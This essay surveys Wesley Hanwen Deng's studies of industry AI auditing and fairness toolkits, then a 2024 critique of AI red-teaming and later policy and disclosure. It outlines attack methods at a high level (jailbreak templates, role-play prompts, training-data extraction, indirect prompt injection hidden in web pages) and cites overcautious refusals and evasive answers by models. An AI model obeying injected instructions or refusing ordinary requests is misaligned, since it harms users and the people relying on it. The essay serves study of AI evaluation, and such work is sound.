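# Wesley Hanwen Deng on user-engaged AI auditing and the limits of red-teaming

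## Who is Wesley Hanwen Deng, and what did he learn about how companies check AI for harm?

Wesley Hanwen Deng is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems around them. He studies how companies look for harm in their own AI products, and he builds software that lets ordinary users help with the search. According to his homepage, he studied computer science as an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, where he did research with Niloufar Salehi and Kimiko Ryokai. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, advised by Kenneth Holstein and Motahhare Eslami. Holstein co-wrote all three industry studies that Deng led there in 2022 and 2023, and Eslami co-wrote two. Deng is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, in its group for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.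 According to his Microsoft Research staff page, *Wesley Deng*, he works on evaluating generative AI across Microsoft's products, especially agentic systems, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

### Audits and red teams

Auditing an algorithm means querying it repeatedly and studying its outputs to learn how it behaves and whom it may harm, which doesn't require seeing the code. Experts do most of this work, and they miss things. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. Experts may lack the cultural knowledge to know where to look, and some harms appear only when people use a system in ways that no expert foresaw. User-engaged auditing tries to address this by having ordinary users of a system, called user auditors, actively search for harmful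 behaviour, often alongside its developers. Twitter tried the idea in 2021 with an "algorithmic bias bounty", a contest that invited users to find harmful bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) broadly defines red-teaming as testing a system's safety and security by methodically probing it as an adversary would.

One example shows how auditing differs from red-teaming. While preparing the auditing tool WeAudit, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched a volunteer test Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures. The volunteer typed "An African man and his car", looked at the results and began to suspect a bias in the objects that the model places beside people. So the volunteer tried the same prompt with "in the U.S." added, and then with "in Africa". This was an audit because any customer might type those words, and the volunteer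 needed to compare the pictures to find a pattern. A red team would start by imagining someone with a bad purpose, such as getting a demeaning picture that the model's safety filter ought to block, and would need only one reworded or disguised request to get through.

Companies don't clearly separate "auditing" from "red-teaming". The practitioners (people who build, test or manage AI products) whom Deng and colleagues interviewed for WeAudit had all brought in outside users to test their systems, and some of them called this "red-teaming", depending on where they worked. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) also used the term in different ways. Staff at firms that do red-teaming under contract described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described testing in advance to keep the AI from producing harmful content, a description that also fits an audit.

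Researchers also disagree about whether red-teaming is a form of auditing, and Deng has co-written papers presenting each view. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) classes it as one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey, cites an older view from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. A reader who learns that a company "red-teamed" its image model therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone compared the cars.

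### Software that measures fairness

Many companies first turned to fairness toolkits, software that measures or reduces differences in how a model treats groups of people. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which has more than 71 ways of detecting bias. Choosing among such metrics is hard because a model can satisfy one and fail another. For example, demographic parity requires a model to select the same share of each group, while equalized odds requires it to be right equally often about the people in each group who should be selected, and wrong equally often about those who should not. Suppose that 30% of the boys in a school and 20% of the girls need tutoring. A model that selects exactly those pupils makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it misses demographic parity by ten percentage points. Which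 metric matters depends on what the school wants the tutoring to achieve, which the software can't determine.

Earlier researchers had asked practitioners for their opinions of such toolkits, but Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched people use them in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. The eleven practitioners who finished the exercise had all run into fairness problems in their jobs, and none had used a toolkit before. Each built a model from records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools to predict performance, so that teachers could decide who should get tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360, picked one, and tried to apply it to their own model while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran an anonymous online survey, in which 56 practitioners completed at least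 one section and 21 completed all of it.

Before anyone had opened a toolkit, nine of the eleven assumed that sex was sensitive data, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such columns. Computer scientists call this mistake "fairness through unawareness". A model trained without a pupil's sex can still infer it from correlated columns, and none of the seven considered whether the columns they kept might act as stand-ins. A team that deletes the column altogether also can't check whether the model errs more often about girls than about boys.

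The toolkits then influenced how participants framed the problem. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade. Both toolkits gave better support for classification, which sorts pupils into categories, and five of the seven switched to it. One changed to the type of model used in Fairlearn's example because it was "easier this way". Only two participants objected that software should not decide what question one asks. Most copied their code straight from the tutorials, and just one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive data.

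The participants were beginners, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit they set may have affected how people worked. But participants said they would do the same at work, and 14 of the 24 people who answered the survey's last question agreed that they look for the fastest available fix when a fairness problem comes up. Only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Participants wanted to ask teachers, lawyers and the people who had collected the data, but a toolkit made for an engineer working alone gave them no way to do so. Easier software would not necessarily help, since lowering the barrier too far would also make careless use easier. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest building warnings and checklists into the toolkit.

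In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that, since 2023, companies have been adopting these toolkits and adapting them to daily work. But in interviews published as late as 2025, practitioners who wanted to use the toolkits often still did not understand crucial differences between the metrics.

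### Asking users to look

Even a well-chosen metric produces an aggregate figure, such as a gap in error rates between two groups. This works much better for harms caused by wrong decisions, like a refused loan, than for representational harm, which a system does by how it portrays a group, for example by stereotyping or erasing it. Recognizing representational harm requires knowing what the portrayal means to the people portrayed.

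In the 2023 auditing study, practitioners gave this as one of their main reasons for turning to users. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies, all of whom had already tried to involve users in testing. They then worked with 11 of them to design a form for reporting an audit and two deliberately extreme plans for running one. Developers controlled everything in the first plan, while users did in the second and the company saw only the results. The researchers wanted to see what practitioners would object to, and did not intend to build either plan.

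A machine-learning engineer in the study first used toolkits to measure bias in language software, then moved to group discussions because the measurements didn't show why people with certain identities felt offended. A data scientist who worked on recommendations had a metric for how "diverse" they were, but users turned out to disagree about what diverse meant. Others wanted help with their own blind spots. One team had invented fictional users to stand in for real ones, but found that these reflected only what the team already knew. Some wanted evidence to persuade colleagues. A technical lead found that complaints from real users moved business owners in a way that graphs of unfairness did not.

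Finding the right users was hard. A user-experience (UX) researcher whose team wanted to audit an image search service tried to list the combinations of identities to cover and ended up with "a billion different categories". Another company, with few Asian employees, struggled to recruit people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries might offend. Six of the 12 relied heavily on personal networks or earlier customers, which tends to bring in the kind of people a company already knows. All 12 said privacy and legal concerns made it difficult to collect demographic information, so a team may need auditors of a particular background but be unable to ask people about theirs.

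Users also need guidance. Without it, some misunderstood the task or sent reports with too little detail to act on. Eight practitioners wanted to give more guidance, and six worried that guidance would undermine the audit. If a company asks users whether an output is biased against women, they will look for that bias and report concerns the company already had. Deng and colleagues offer no formula for how much guidance is enough, and there may not be one, since the audit is meant to find problems the team did not think to ask about.

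The most serious problem arises after auditors submit their reports. Companies often run these audits on the crowdsourcing systems they already use for labelling data, which usually go by majority vote. In ordinary labelling, a worker who contradicts everyone else is probably careless, and the machine-learning engineer said that one would throw out that person's answers. In an audit, that person may matter most. The engineer imagined a sample that everyone passes as harmless except "auditor number 39", who has found a problem the others missed. If one auditor in 50 belongs to the group that a sentence insults, and nobody else recognises the insult, the sentence passes by 49 votes to one. With ten times as many auditors in the same proportions, it would still pass, by 490 votes to ten.

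Abandoning the vote creates other problems. Auditor number 39 might have misread the sentence, and someone would have to read the explanation to find out. A product manager with thousands of reports wondered how anyone could find the valuable ones. All 12 practitioners also said that they needed clear figures to persuade their leadership and colleagues. One UX researcher, asked what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, could offer only "a complex story", and a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

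Companies may not act on even a clear finding. Six of the 12 brought up bad publicity. The UX researcher from the image search team recalled users who looked for the worst output they could find and made it a social media story instead of reporting it. A researcher at another company thought the proposed audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". Eight said that companies prioritize some users' complaints over others'. "It's all about [the] yelling power of the users," said a product lead at an academic search company, who expected a complaint from a major research institute to get priority over the same complaint from one person at a community college. Data scientists would not approve a study with a community the company had never served without large-scale evidence of a problem, and there was no such evidence because nobody had counted that community as users.

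Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing from security bug bounties, in which an outsider reports a flaw privately, the company gets a fixed time to repair it, and the outsider may publish if it does not. Users could still threaten to go public, which is most of the power they have, but the company would get a chance to act first. Firms that fear headlines may not agree to a deadline, though. The researchers also interviewed neither users nor the participants' bosses, so the study relies on what the participants said about both.

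### Who does the work

Three of those 12 practitioners worked on fairness because they cared about it, even though it was not part of their job. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied the daily work of such people. They spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers. They interviewed 17 of them and held a series of five workshops with 12, six of whom had also been interviewed. In the workshops, participants compared their experiences across companies and mapped out how they would like the work to go.

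Deng and colleagues described a division of labour in which data scientists and engineers judged a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew what customers complained about but often could not turn a complaint into a test that an engineer would run. Somebody had to translate between the two groups, which the researchers call bridging. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations of the model's false positives and false negatives for the product's actual uses. A data scientist in healthcare wrote a glossary with UX researchers that explained equalized odds and demographic parity through situations from their own service. An engineer at a small consultancy, tired of answering the same questions, wrote a crash course on fairness in their spare time, and it became standard reading for new staff.

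When their company offered no support, people attached their work to something it already took seriously. One data scientist's fairness checklist was repeatedly rejected. At a colleague's suggestion, the questions were added to the privacy assessment, a form that every team had to complete before a launch. A product manager scored models from one to ten and gave low marks to those without any fairness analysis, reasoning that engineers "just don't like low scores". Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking. It worked, but the people who did it were uneasy about it. They knew that a score out of ten leaves out most of what users had told them, and the data scientist doubted that the fairness questions could stay in the privacy form. Everyone who had used the privacy process this way worked for a firm with at least 25,000 employees, and a start-up may have no such form.

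The burden fell on the volunteers. Most of their employers left fairness work out of annual evaluations, so hours spent on a glossary or a workshop didn't count towards them. Colleagues thought one meeting was enough. When a designer scheduled a second workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the first. The engineer who wrote the crash course, a woman of colour, was frustrated that others avoided responsibility and uncomfortable about having to lecture them. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies include this work in job descriptions and performance targets, but admit that a fairness target brings back the habit of reducing fairness to a number.

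### How far such evidence goes

"Eight of 12" can't be generalised to two-thirds of the industry, because a practitioner who never mentions the company's reputation in an open conversation may be untroubled by it or may not have thought of it. The participants in these studies also chose to take part. All 12 in the auditing study worked in the United States, most of them at large companies, and all were passionate about the subject. Companies where nobody checks for harm had no one to take part, so the interviews probably make industry practice look better than it is, although people with a grievance may also have been keener to talk. The interviews can still establish that a problem exists and how it comes about. The example of auditor number 39 doesn't depend on a large sample, because the argument against majority voting holds wherever few people can recognise a harm.

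The 2026 review provides some evidence of how common the problems are. Deng and colleagues found practitioners describing the same lack of organisational support in more than 120 of its 161 studies, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to a few companies. This agreement doesn't remove the sampling problem, though, because most of the studies were designed in similar ways, with 106 using interviews, only two running controlled experiments, and only nine including participants from Asia. Most also dealt with older systems that classify or predict. When the review's search ended in August 2025, few researchers had studied how companies check generative AI, for which red-teaming had become the favoured method.

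## What did the 2024 red-teaming paper examine, and what did it find?

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, mentions red-teaming eight times and defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It adds that the testing is "often" done in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation, and "most often" by a dedicated team using adversarial methods, but requires none of this. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, this definition is broader than the usual meaning in security because nobody has to play the attacker. A company that hired hackers for six months would meet it, and one that had fifty customers compare pictures of people and their cars might too.

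Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had used very similar words. It borrowed a definition of red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and said OpenAI applied the term "informally" to several kinds of adversarial testing. The order attached legal duties to the term. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their test results. Until NIST finished, developers had to report on a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons and the possibility that a model could copy itself. The order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA.

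Feffer and colleagues listed the questions that the definition left open. Which harms can red-teaming catch, and which should it? Who should take part besides the developers, and with what resources? How should a company document, report and manage what the testers find? Is red-teaming enough to establish that a model is safe, or are other tests needed too? They asked whether red-teaming was "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". Developers were unsure too, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, conceded in its 2023 brief *AI Red Teaming* that people lacked a clear definition.

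### Who wrote the paper, and how

Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Zachary Lipton and Hoda Heidari, all at Carnegie Mellon, posted the first version in January 2024. Deng joined later and was an author by the third version, in August. He is listed third of five authors on the October version, which won a best paper award at the AIES conference. The January version drew on six public red-teaming exercises and the research literature. A later version added the analysis of public comments to NIST, though Deng did not necessarily write it.

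The researchers asked much the same questions of all their material: what people meant by red-teaming, which system they tested and for which risks, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened to the results. Two of them then separately reviewed the notes to identify common themes. The findings describe practice up to early 2024.

### Six exercises

Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching for reports and news stories. They warn that companies may do more than they disclose, so the cases aren't a representative sample.

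| System tested | Run by | Testers | Harmful behaviour made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Experts | No specific examples |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Experts from inside and outside the company | Some examples |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Other language models | Some examples |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 324 crowdworkers | All 38,961 recorded attacks |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Experts on national security risks | No specific examples |
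| Chatbots from several companies | AI Village, at the hacker conference DEF CON | About 2,200 attendees | No specific examples |

The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds, or language models. Experts had few limits on their time, and sometimes no instructions beyond a rough list of priorities. Two of the expert efforts lasted six or seven months before release. Some experts also got versions of a model without its safety measures. At OpenAI, testers could compare GPT-4 with and without these measures and see how much harder they made an attack. Crowd members had 30 to 50 minutes per task and could use the model only through its ordinary interface. Language models were limited mainly by computing power and the number of prompts. They also relied on software to recognise offensive replies. This software had been trained on existing collections of offensive conversations, so it covered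 only certain kinds of offence.

Anthropic's project and the DEF CON event aren't directly comparable by length, though. In *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, Anthropic reports spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months. At DEF CON, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people each took one 50-minute slot. That adds up to 1,870 hours, roughly twelve times Anthropic's total. Each person sent an average of 73 messages, or one every 41 seconds, whereas a biologist with six months can think about a suspicious answer and come back to it later.

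Crowds tended to look for failures they could find quickly. The clearest evidence comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the main source for the case listed as Claude 1, although the models tested were research systems of several sizes. Crowdworkers chatted with an AI assistant, tried to make it behave badly and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which leaves about six minutes for each conversation. Someone paid this way loses money by spending half an hour on a subtle failure. Some workers wrote a single template asking for an insulting word and sent it repeatedly, changing only the target and the first letter. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks.

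The 38,961 attacks in the published collection left other kinds of failure untested. The models had learned from computer code as well as prose, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. Anthropic staff who tried the models informally found that one would produce offensive material if asked to play a malicious character, but the collection contained no attacks of that type.

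Feffer and colleagues attribute the repetition mainly to limited time and resources, while Ganguli and colleagues point to the pay. Giving people more time while still paying them by the set would leave them with the same reason to repeat a trick. Feffer and colleagues suggest trying a crowd with more open instructions and greater resources, which none of the six exercises did. The DEF CON organisers offered points for 20 predefined challenges instead of pay. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers advises limiting the number of messages per conversation in the easier challenges, so that people have to try different things instead of persisting until the model complies.

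Judging the results was also difficult. At a trial event before DEF CON, the same organiser couldn't grade several submissions for lack of the right cultural background. This is the problem of auditor number 39 again, except that here the person who can't see the harm is the grader. The number of successful attacks a company reports also depends partly on who judges them. When Anthropic had three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, they and the original attacker often disagreed about which had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the question was reduced to yes or no.

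In half the cases, the public could see specific examples of what went wrong. Anthropic released its full collection of attacks, while OpenAI and DeepMind published a selection. In the other cases, the organisers considered the details too sensitive to release, which is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons. It is harder to see why no organisation gave the full cost of its exercise. Feffer and colleagues note that outsiders would need this figure to know whether they could afford a test of their own. The White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called outside red-teaming an effective way to identify new risks. It was published in the same month as the DEF CON event, before the organisers' full report.

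All six exercises revealed harmful or risky behaviour, but developers made or proposed repairs, and none decided to withhold the model. DeepMind described some of its ideas in detail, such as training a model with penalties for bad outputs, but descriptions were often too sparse for outsiders to tell whether the problems had gone away. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product, while an outside team might recommend it but usually can't enforce it. That is plausible, but six releases out of six is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because a company that shelved a model after a bad test would have had little reason to publish a report. A company that can repair a fault may also have no reason to cancel the release.

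The best argument for red-teaming in these cases is that, in every one, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The developers had already evaluated all these models in other ways, for example with automatic toxicity scores and sets of factual questions. Most of the exercises weren't designed to compare methods, so this is uncertain, but Anthropic's experiment did allow a comparison. The company had earlier tested a simple safety measure, showing the model 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and it worked well against a fixed list of prompts. Against people who could change their approach after each reply, the model did no better than one shown a single sample conversation. Ganguli and colleagues think the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial.

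In the same experiment, the hardest system to attack drafted 16 answers and offered only the two that a trained scorer ranked least harmful. It tended to stay harmless by evading questions. The attack success rate alone would not reveal this, so someone still has to read the conversations.

### What 104 research papers tested

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 papers on testing generative AI and sorted them by the kind of risk and the method. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is and how serious it is. Their main example is hate speech, which has many definitions. They also count requests for bomb-making instructions as dissentive. These requests are a standard test, even though related information is in Wikipedia and popular novels. An answer proves that the safeguards are weak but is not necessarily alarming in itself. A risk is "consentive" if people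 agree on both the definition and the danger, so that a properly working system should not produce such an output in any context. Their examples include leaking private information, revealing training data and writing insecure code.

Their methods fall into four groups:

- **Brute force:** people write the tests and check the answers by hand, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.
- **Brute force with AI:** a language model writes many of the tests, or looks for errors in the answers.
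- **Algorithmic search:** a program starts from one request and keeps altering it, at random or guided by the results, until the system fails.
- **Targeted attack:** the tester aims at a particular part of the system, such as a stage of its training or its weaker safeguards in languages with little training data.

| Risk | Brute force | Brute force with AI | Algorithmic search | Targeted attack | All methods |
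|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissentive | 15 | 23 | 12 | 19 | 69 |
| Consentive | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All papers | 20 | 42 | 14 | 28 | 104 |

The two papers under "neither" introduced methods without defining harm in advance, on the grounds that testers may have to work out what counts as harm from scratch for each system.

Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, meaning behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have put "undue effort" into these risks rather than into those that are unacceptable in every context. They add that training models to avoid disputed content has made some models overcautious. One example, from Röttger and colleagues (2023), is a model that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

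The counts don't show that the effort was misplaced. One of the main search terms was "jailbreak", the usual word for getting a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, so the search favoured papers about forbidden content. It may have missed papers on how models leak private data, which might use neither that word nor "red-teaming", although the researchers also followed up references. Disputed risks can still be grave. The dissentive group includes tests of whether a model will plan the destruction of humanity. It would also include most representational harm, since people disagree about which portrayals are demeaning, and that kind of harm led the practitioners in Deng's interviews to ask users for help.

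The distinction is also less clear than the table suggests, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that risks lie on a spectrum. For example, they class phishing material (messages that trick people into handing over passwords) as consentive, but a company needs convincing examples to train its staff to recognise it. The categories are most useful for showing testers what they must decide beforehand. A tester has to choose whose definition of hate speech applies before looking for it, but can define and count leaks of medical records without making that choice.

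The papers also differed on what an attacker can do. In some, the attacker could only type requests into a chatbot, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data or run a copy of the model without its safety training. A system might resist every typed request but have no defence against the other attacks, so a finding that a model "withstood red-teaming" means little without the threat model, that is, which risks the testers looked for and what they assumed an attacker could do.

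Most developers made little public response to the problems that researchers reported. Feffer and colleagues found a rare exception in OpenAI's response to Nasr and colleagues (2023), who had got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and banned it in its terms of use, but only after the paper came out. Deng and colleagues had suggested a similar deadline for user audits, but in this case publication seems to have had more effect than the private warning.

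### What people told NIST

In December 2023 NIST asked the public for advice on carrying out the order. Feffer and colleagues read the comments and found wide agreement that red-teaming needed a definition. Google complained that people used the term as a "catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing. Even companies with experience of red-teaming wanted concrete guidance. Many commenters supplied their own definitions, which did not always match. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said red-teaming prompts look like ordinary language, which would exclude some of the machine-generated attacks in the 104 papers.

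Many respondents also wanted NIST to separate tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it, including its data and user interface. OpenAI explained that it would test ChatGPT again after changing the interface, even if the model stayed the same. Private individuals mostly objected to deepfakes and to companies training models on artists' work without consent, problems that red-teaming would not address.

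Companies and civil society groups disagreed about outside testers. Google wanted "flexible" guidelines that would require outside testers only where "necessary and technologically feasible", but didn't explain how to judge feasibility. Intel proposed starting with technical experts and professional red-teamers and adding specialists in other subjects as needed, to control costs. Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved from the start and throughout a system's life. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked for red teams that represent a product's expected users, and Mozilla wanted independent audits and tools to help outsiders carry them out.

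Feffer and colleagues read the companies' replies as an attempt to deflect responsibility. The paper doesn't report how many respondents took each position. Comments to a regulator are partly lobbying on all sides, so the replies are better evidence of what each group wanted from the rules than of what it did. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues (2023), 98% of respondents agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models, though someone could agree with that and still oppose a rule requiring it.

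Google also proposed that companies should have to publish a weakness only if users need to act on it or an attacker has already exploited it and affected users. This is ordinary practice for security holes that a company can fix quietly, but it fits representational harm badly. Such harm involves no attacker, and there may be no update for users to install, so a company could learn that its image model demeans a group of people and have no duty to tell them.

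## Is it fair to call red-teaming security theater?

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, coined the phrase "security theater" in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One of his examples is the guard in an office lobby who checks visitors' photo IDs. The check reassures people in the building but stops almost nobody, because burglars have photo IDs too. The phrase is now best known from complaints about airport screening, and Feffer and colleagues cite a 2014 article on that subject as their source for it.

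All six exercises in the 2024 paper found harmful behaviour, so red-teaming itself isn't much like security theater. Feffer and colleagues criticise what people claim a red team has established. They write that presenting red-teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theater. They call the tests themselves "necessary but perhaps insufficient", and accept that companies may be using red-teaming well in private.

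They go further and say that public talk of red-teaming does more to soothe regulators than to offer a concrete solution. Their evidence supports this claim less well, because published reports can show how little a company disclosed but not whether the disclosure soothed anyone.

### How a test becomes a stamp of approval

Any one exercise covers only some of the ways a model can fail. A method built to catch offensive replies may miss that a chatbot will write phishing messages. Some problems come from how widely a model is used. If most employers in a city screen applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects may get no interviews anywhere, but a red team examining the model would see only one bad answer. So the public needs to know what the testers looked for and what they left out.

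In early 2024, no standard required companies to report what red-teaming found or what they had done about the faults. A company could truthfully announce that fifty experts had red-teamed its new model for six months, however many faults they found and whether or not the company fixed any. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could turn into an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance and gives no further details.

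CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described a related misunderstanding in its 2025 summary of a workshop on AI testing. "We will red-team this AI model for safety" is a promise to measure how safe the model is, but people often take it as a promise that the model will be safe. If a red team gets a forbidden answer out of a chatbot, it has proved that the safeguards can fail, but if it gets none, it has shown only that those testers couldn't get one in the time they had.

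### What a company would have to write down

The paper's remedy is a question bank, a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise.

Before red-teaming starts, the company should record which version of the model it is testing, which safeguards are already in place and what the threat model is. Feffer and colleagues separate three aims that people tend to blur together as "red-teaming": illustrating a few possible faults, searching for a broad range of them, and measuring the risk of a specific one, such as revealing a recipe for explosives. The company should also set a threshold of acceptable risk, define success, and ask who is on the team, what they might overlook and what incentives they have. Asking about incentives might have helped Anthropic in 2022, when crowdworkers paid by the set sent the same template again and again.

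The questions about the exercise itself cover the testers' instructions, access, time, computing power and tools, and whether their resources match those of a real adversary. A fifty-minute conference session, for example, poorly simulates an attack by someone willing to spend a month on it. Afterwards, the company should say who may read the findings, justify anything it withholds, and explain who is responsible for repairs and how it will check that they work.

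Feffer and colleagues want every public report to cover at least four things:

- the resources that the exercise used;
- whether it succeeded by the goals and measures set beforehand;
- what the company did to reduce the risks that testers found;
- any other relevant evaluations of the same system.

The word "beforehand" is important, because a team that chooses its goal after seeing the results can always report success.

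The researchers call the question bank a starting point and leave it to later work to evaluate the questions and write a rubric for judging red-teaming plans. Without a rubric, a company could comply and still reveal very little, for example by giving its threshold of acceptable risk as "low".

### Objections to the charge

The paper relies on public documents, and Feffer and colleagues concede that companies may do far more than they publish. The evidence therefore can't show that companies test badly. But this limit doesn't affect the narrower charge of security theater, because customers deciding whether to trust red-teaming have only the same public documents.

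Six cases are also too few to show how often companies give vague accounts. They are better evidence that no common standard existed, since these prominent exercises differed in what their organisers disclosed and even experienced companies were asking NIST for guidance.

Another worry is that disclosure helps attackers, and CSET adds that companies have proprietary data to protect. This is a good reason not to publish working attacks, but none of the four items requires a company to publish its prompts. A company could report that it spent 400 hours testing for biological weapons risks, found two ways around its safeguards, blocked both and had a second team confirm the fixes, without describing either one. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name significant risks that testers knowingly left unexamined. The worry is stronger there, since attackers could use a list of untested areas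 to decide where to start.

The complaint about "undue effort" on dissentive risks is the weakest part of the paper. Feffer and colleagues say when introducing their categories that they do not consider one type of red-teaming better than another, which is hard to reconcile with calling most of the effort undue. The complaint is also in tension with Deng's work on user audits, which look mainly for contested harms such as demeaning portrayals.

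The harms that people supposedly agree on also depend on context. Phishing messages, for example, can be used in staff training. A blogger who otherwise liked the paper made the same objection in *Research paper* (2024), commenting on the paper's January version, which called the two kinds of risk "subjective" and "objective". The blogger cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that asking whether a model is safe is meaningless unless a context is specified.

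Part of the complaint is defensible. Feffer and colleagues advise testers to define a harm, and justify the definition, before looking for it. The people portrayed have a better claim than engineers to define what counts as a demeaning portrayal. Red teams could therefore test mainly for harms like leaked medical records, while user audits mainly cover contested portrayals. Feffer and colleagues recommend audits alongside red-teaming but don't propose this division. It could never be complete, because some people produce demeaning pictures on purpose, and red teams would still need to test for that.

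### Does the term need tightening?

A loose term may suit a practice as young as red-teaming. CSET considers some ambiguity natural while people are still working out how to test AI systems, and Feffer and colleagues themselves call red-teaming a "valuable big-tent idea".

Data & Society, a research institute, sees more value in red-teaming's looseness. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, its report with the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, treats red-teaming as a field for public-interest experiments. The two organizations argue that a flexible method can uncover many kinds of problems and bring more communities into decisions about AI. They also ask who gets to define a "flaw". If developers wrote a strict definition of red-teaming now, they would largely settle that question themselves.

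CSET is more concerned with measurement. For tests of a model's safeguards, it suggests always giving testers a version without the safeguards for comparison. It also suggests measuring edit distance, the number of characters or words a tester must change in a prompt to get past the safeguards. If changing three letters gets past the old version's safeguards, but getting past the new version's takes a complete rewrite, the safeguards have probably improved. Edit distance doesn't measure whether a picture is insulting, though.

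CSET also thinks red teams should test whole products, because a model that behaves well alone may fail once it exchanges data with a search engine. It wants a body such as NIST to publish best practices. It also considers making developers legally liable for harm, but warns that harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify. Like Data & Society, it sees a place for public red-teaming exercises, partly because ordinary users have few other ways to report how a model behaves.

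The two sets of recommendations are compatible as long as red-teaming remains exploratory. A loose definition becomes a problem when a law or a launch announcement depends on it, because a company could then meet its duty to "red-team" in an afternoon.

### What the law now requires

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. That ended developers' duty under Biden's order to report red-team results to the government.

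The European Union, by contrast, has required adversarial testing since August 2025. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, must evaluate them by standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce such risks. Adversarial testing is therefore one part of evaluation and is connected to repairs, much as Feffer and colleagues recommended. But the documentation is for regulators, and developers don't have to publish it under the article, so a customer may learn no more than before.

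### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Companies have nevertheless begun to publish much more. OpenAI released a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with that model in September. Readers can check its section on jailbreaks and other attacks against the paper's four items.

OpenAI reports the most about results. One test was a benchmark of fixed hostile prompts on biology, violence and hacking, which other AI models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra couldn't pass just by learning one attacker's patterns. Another test was closer to live red-teaming, because automated attackers read each reply and changed their approach. If the attackers got ten attempts, the model passed only if it withstood all ten. Astra did better than its predecessors on both tests.

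Figures for indirect prompt injection, another type of attack, show why the number of attempts matters. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. In OpenAI's automated tests, the average rate of resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one. That is a great improvement, but a 19% risk may still be too high for someone whose assistant can spend money.

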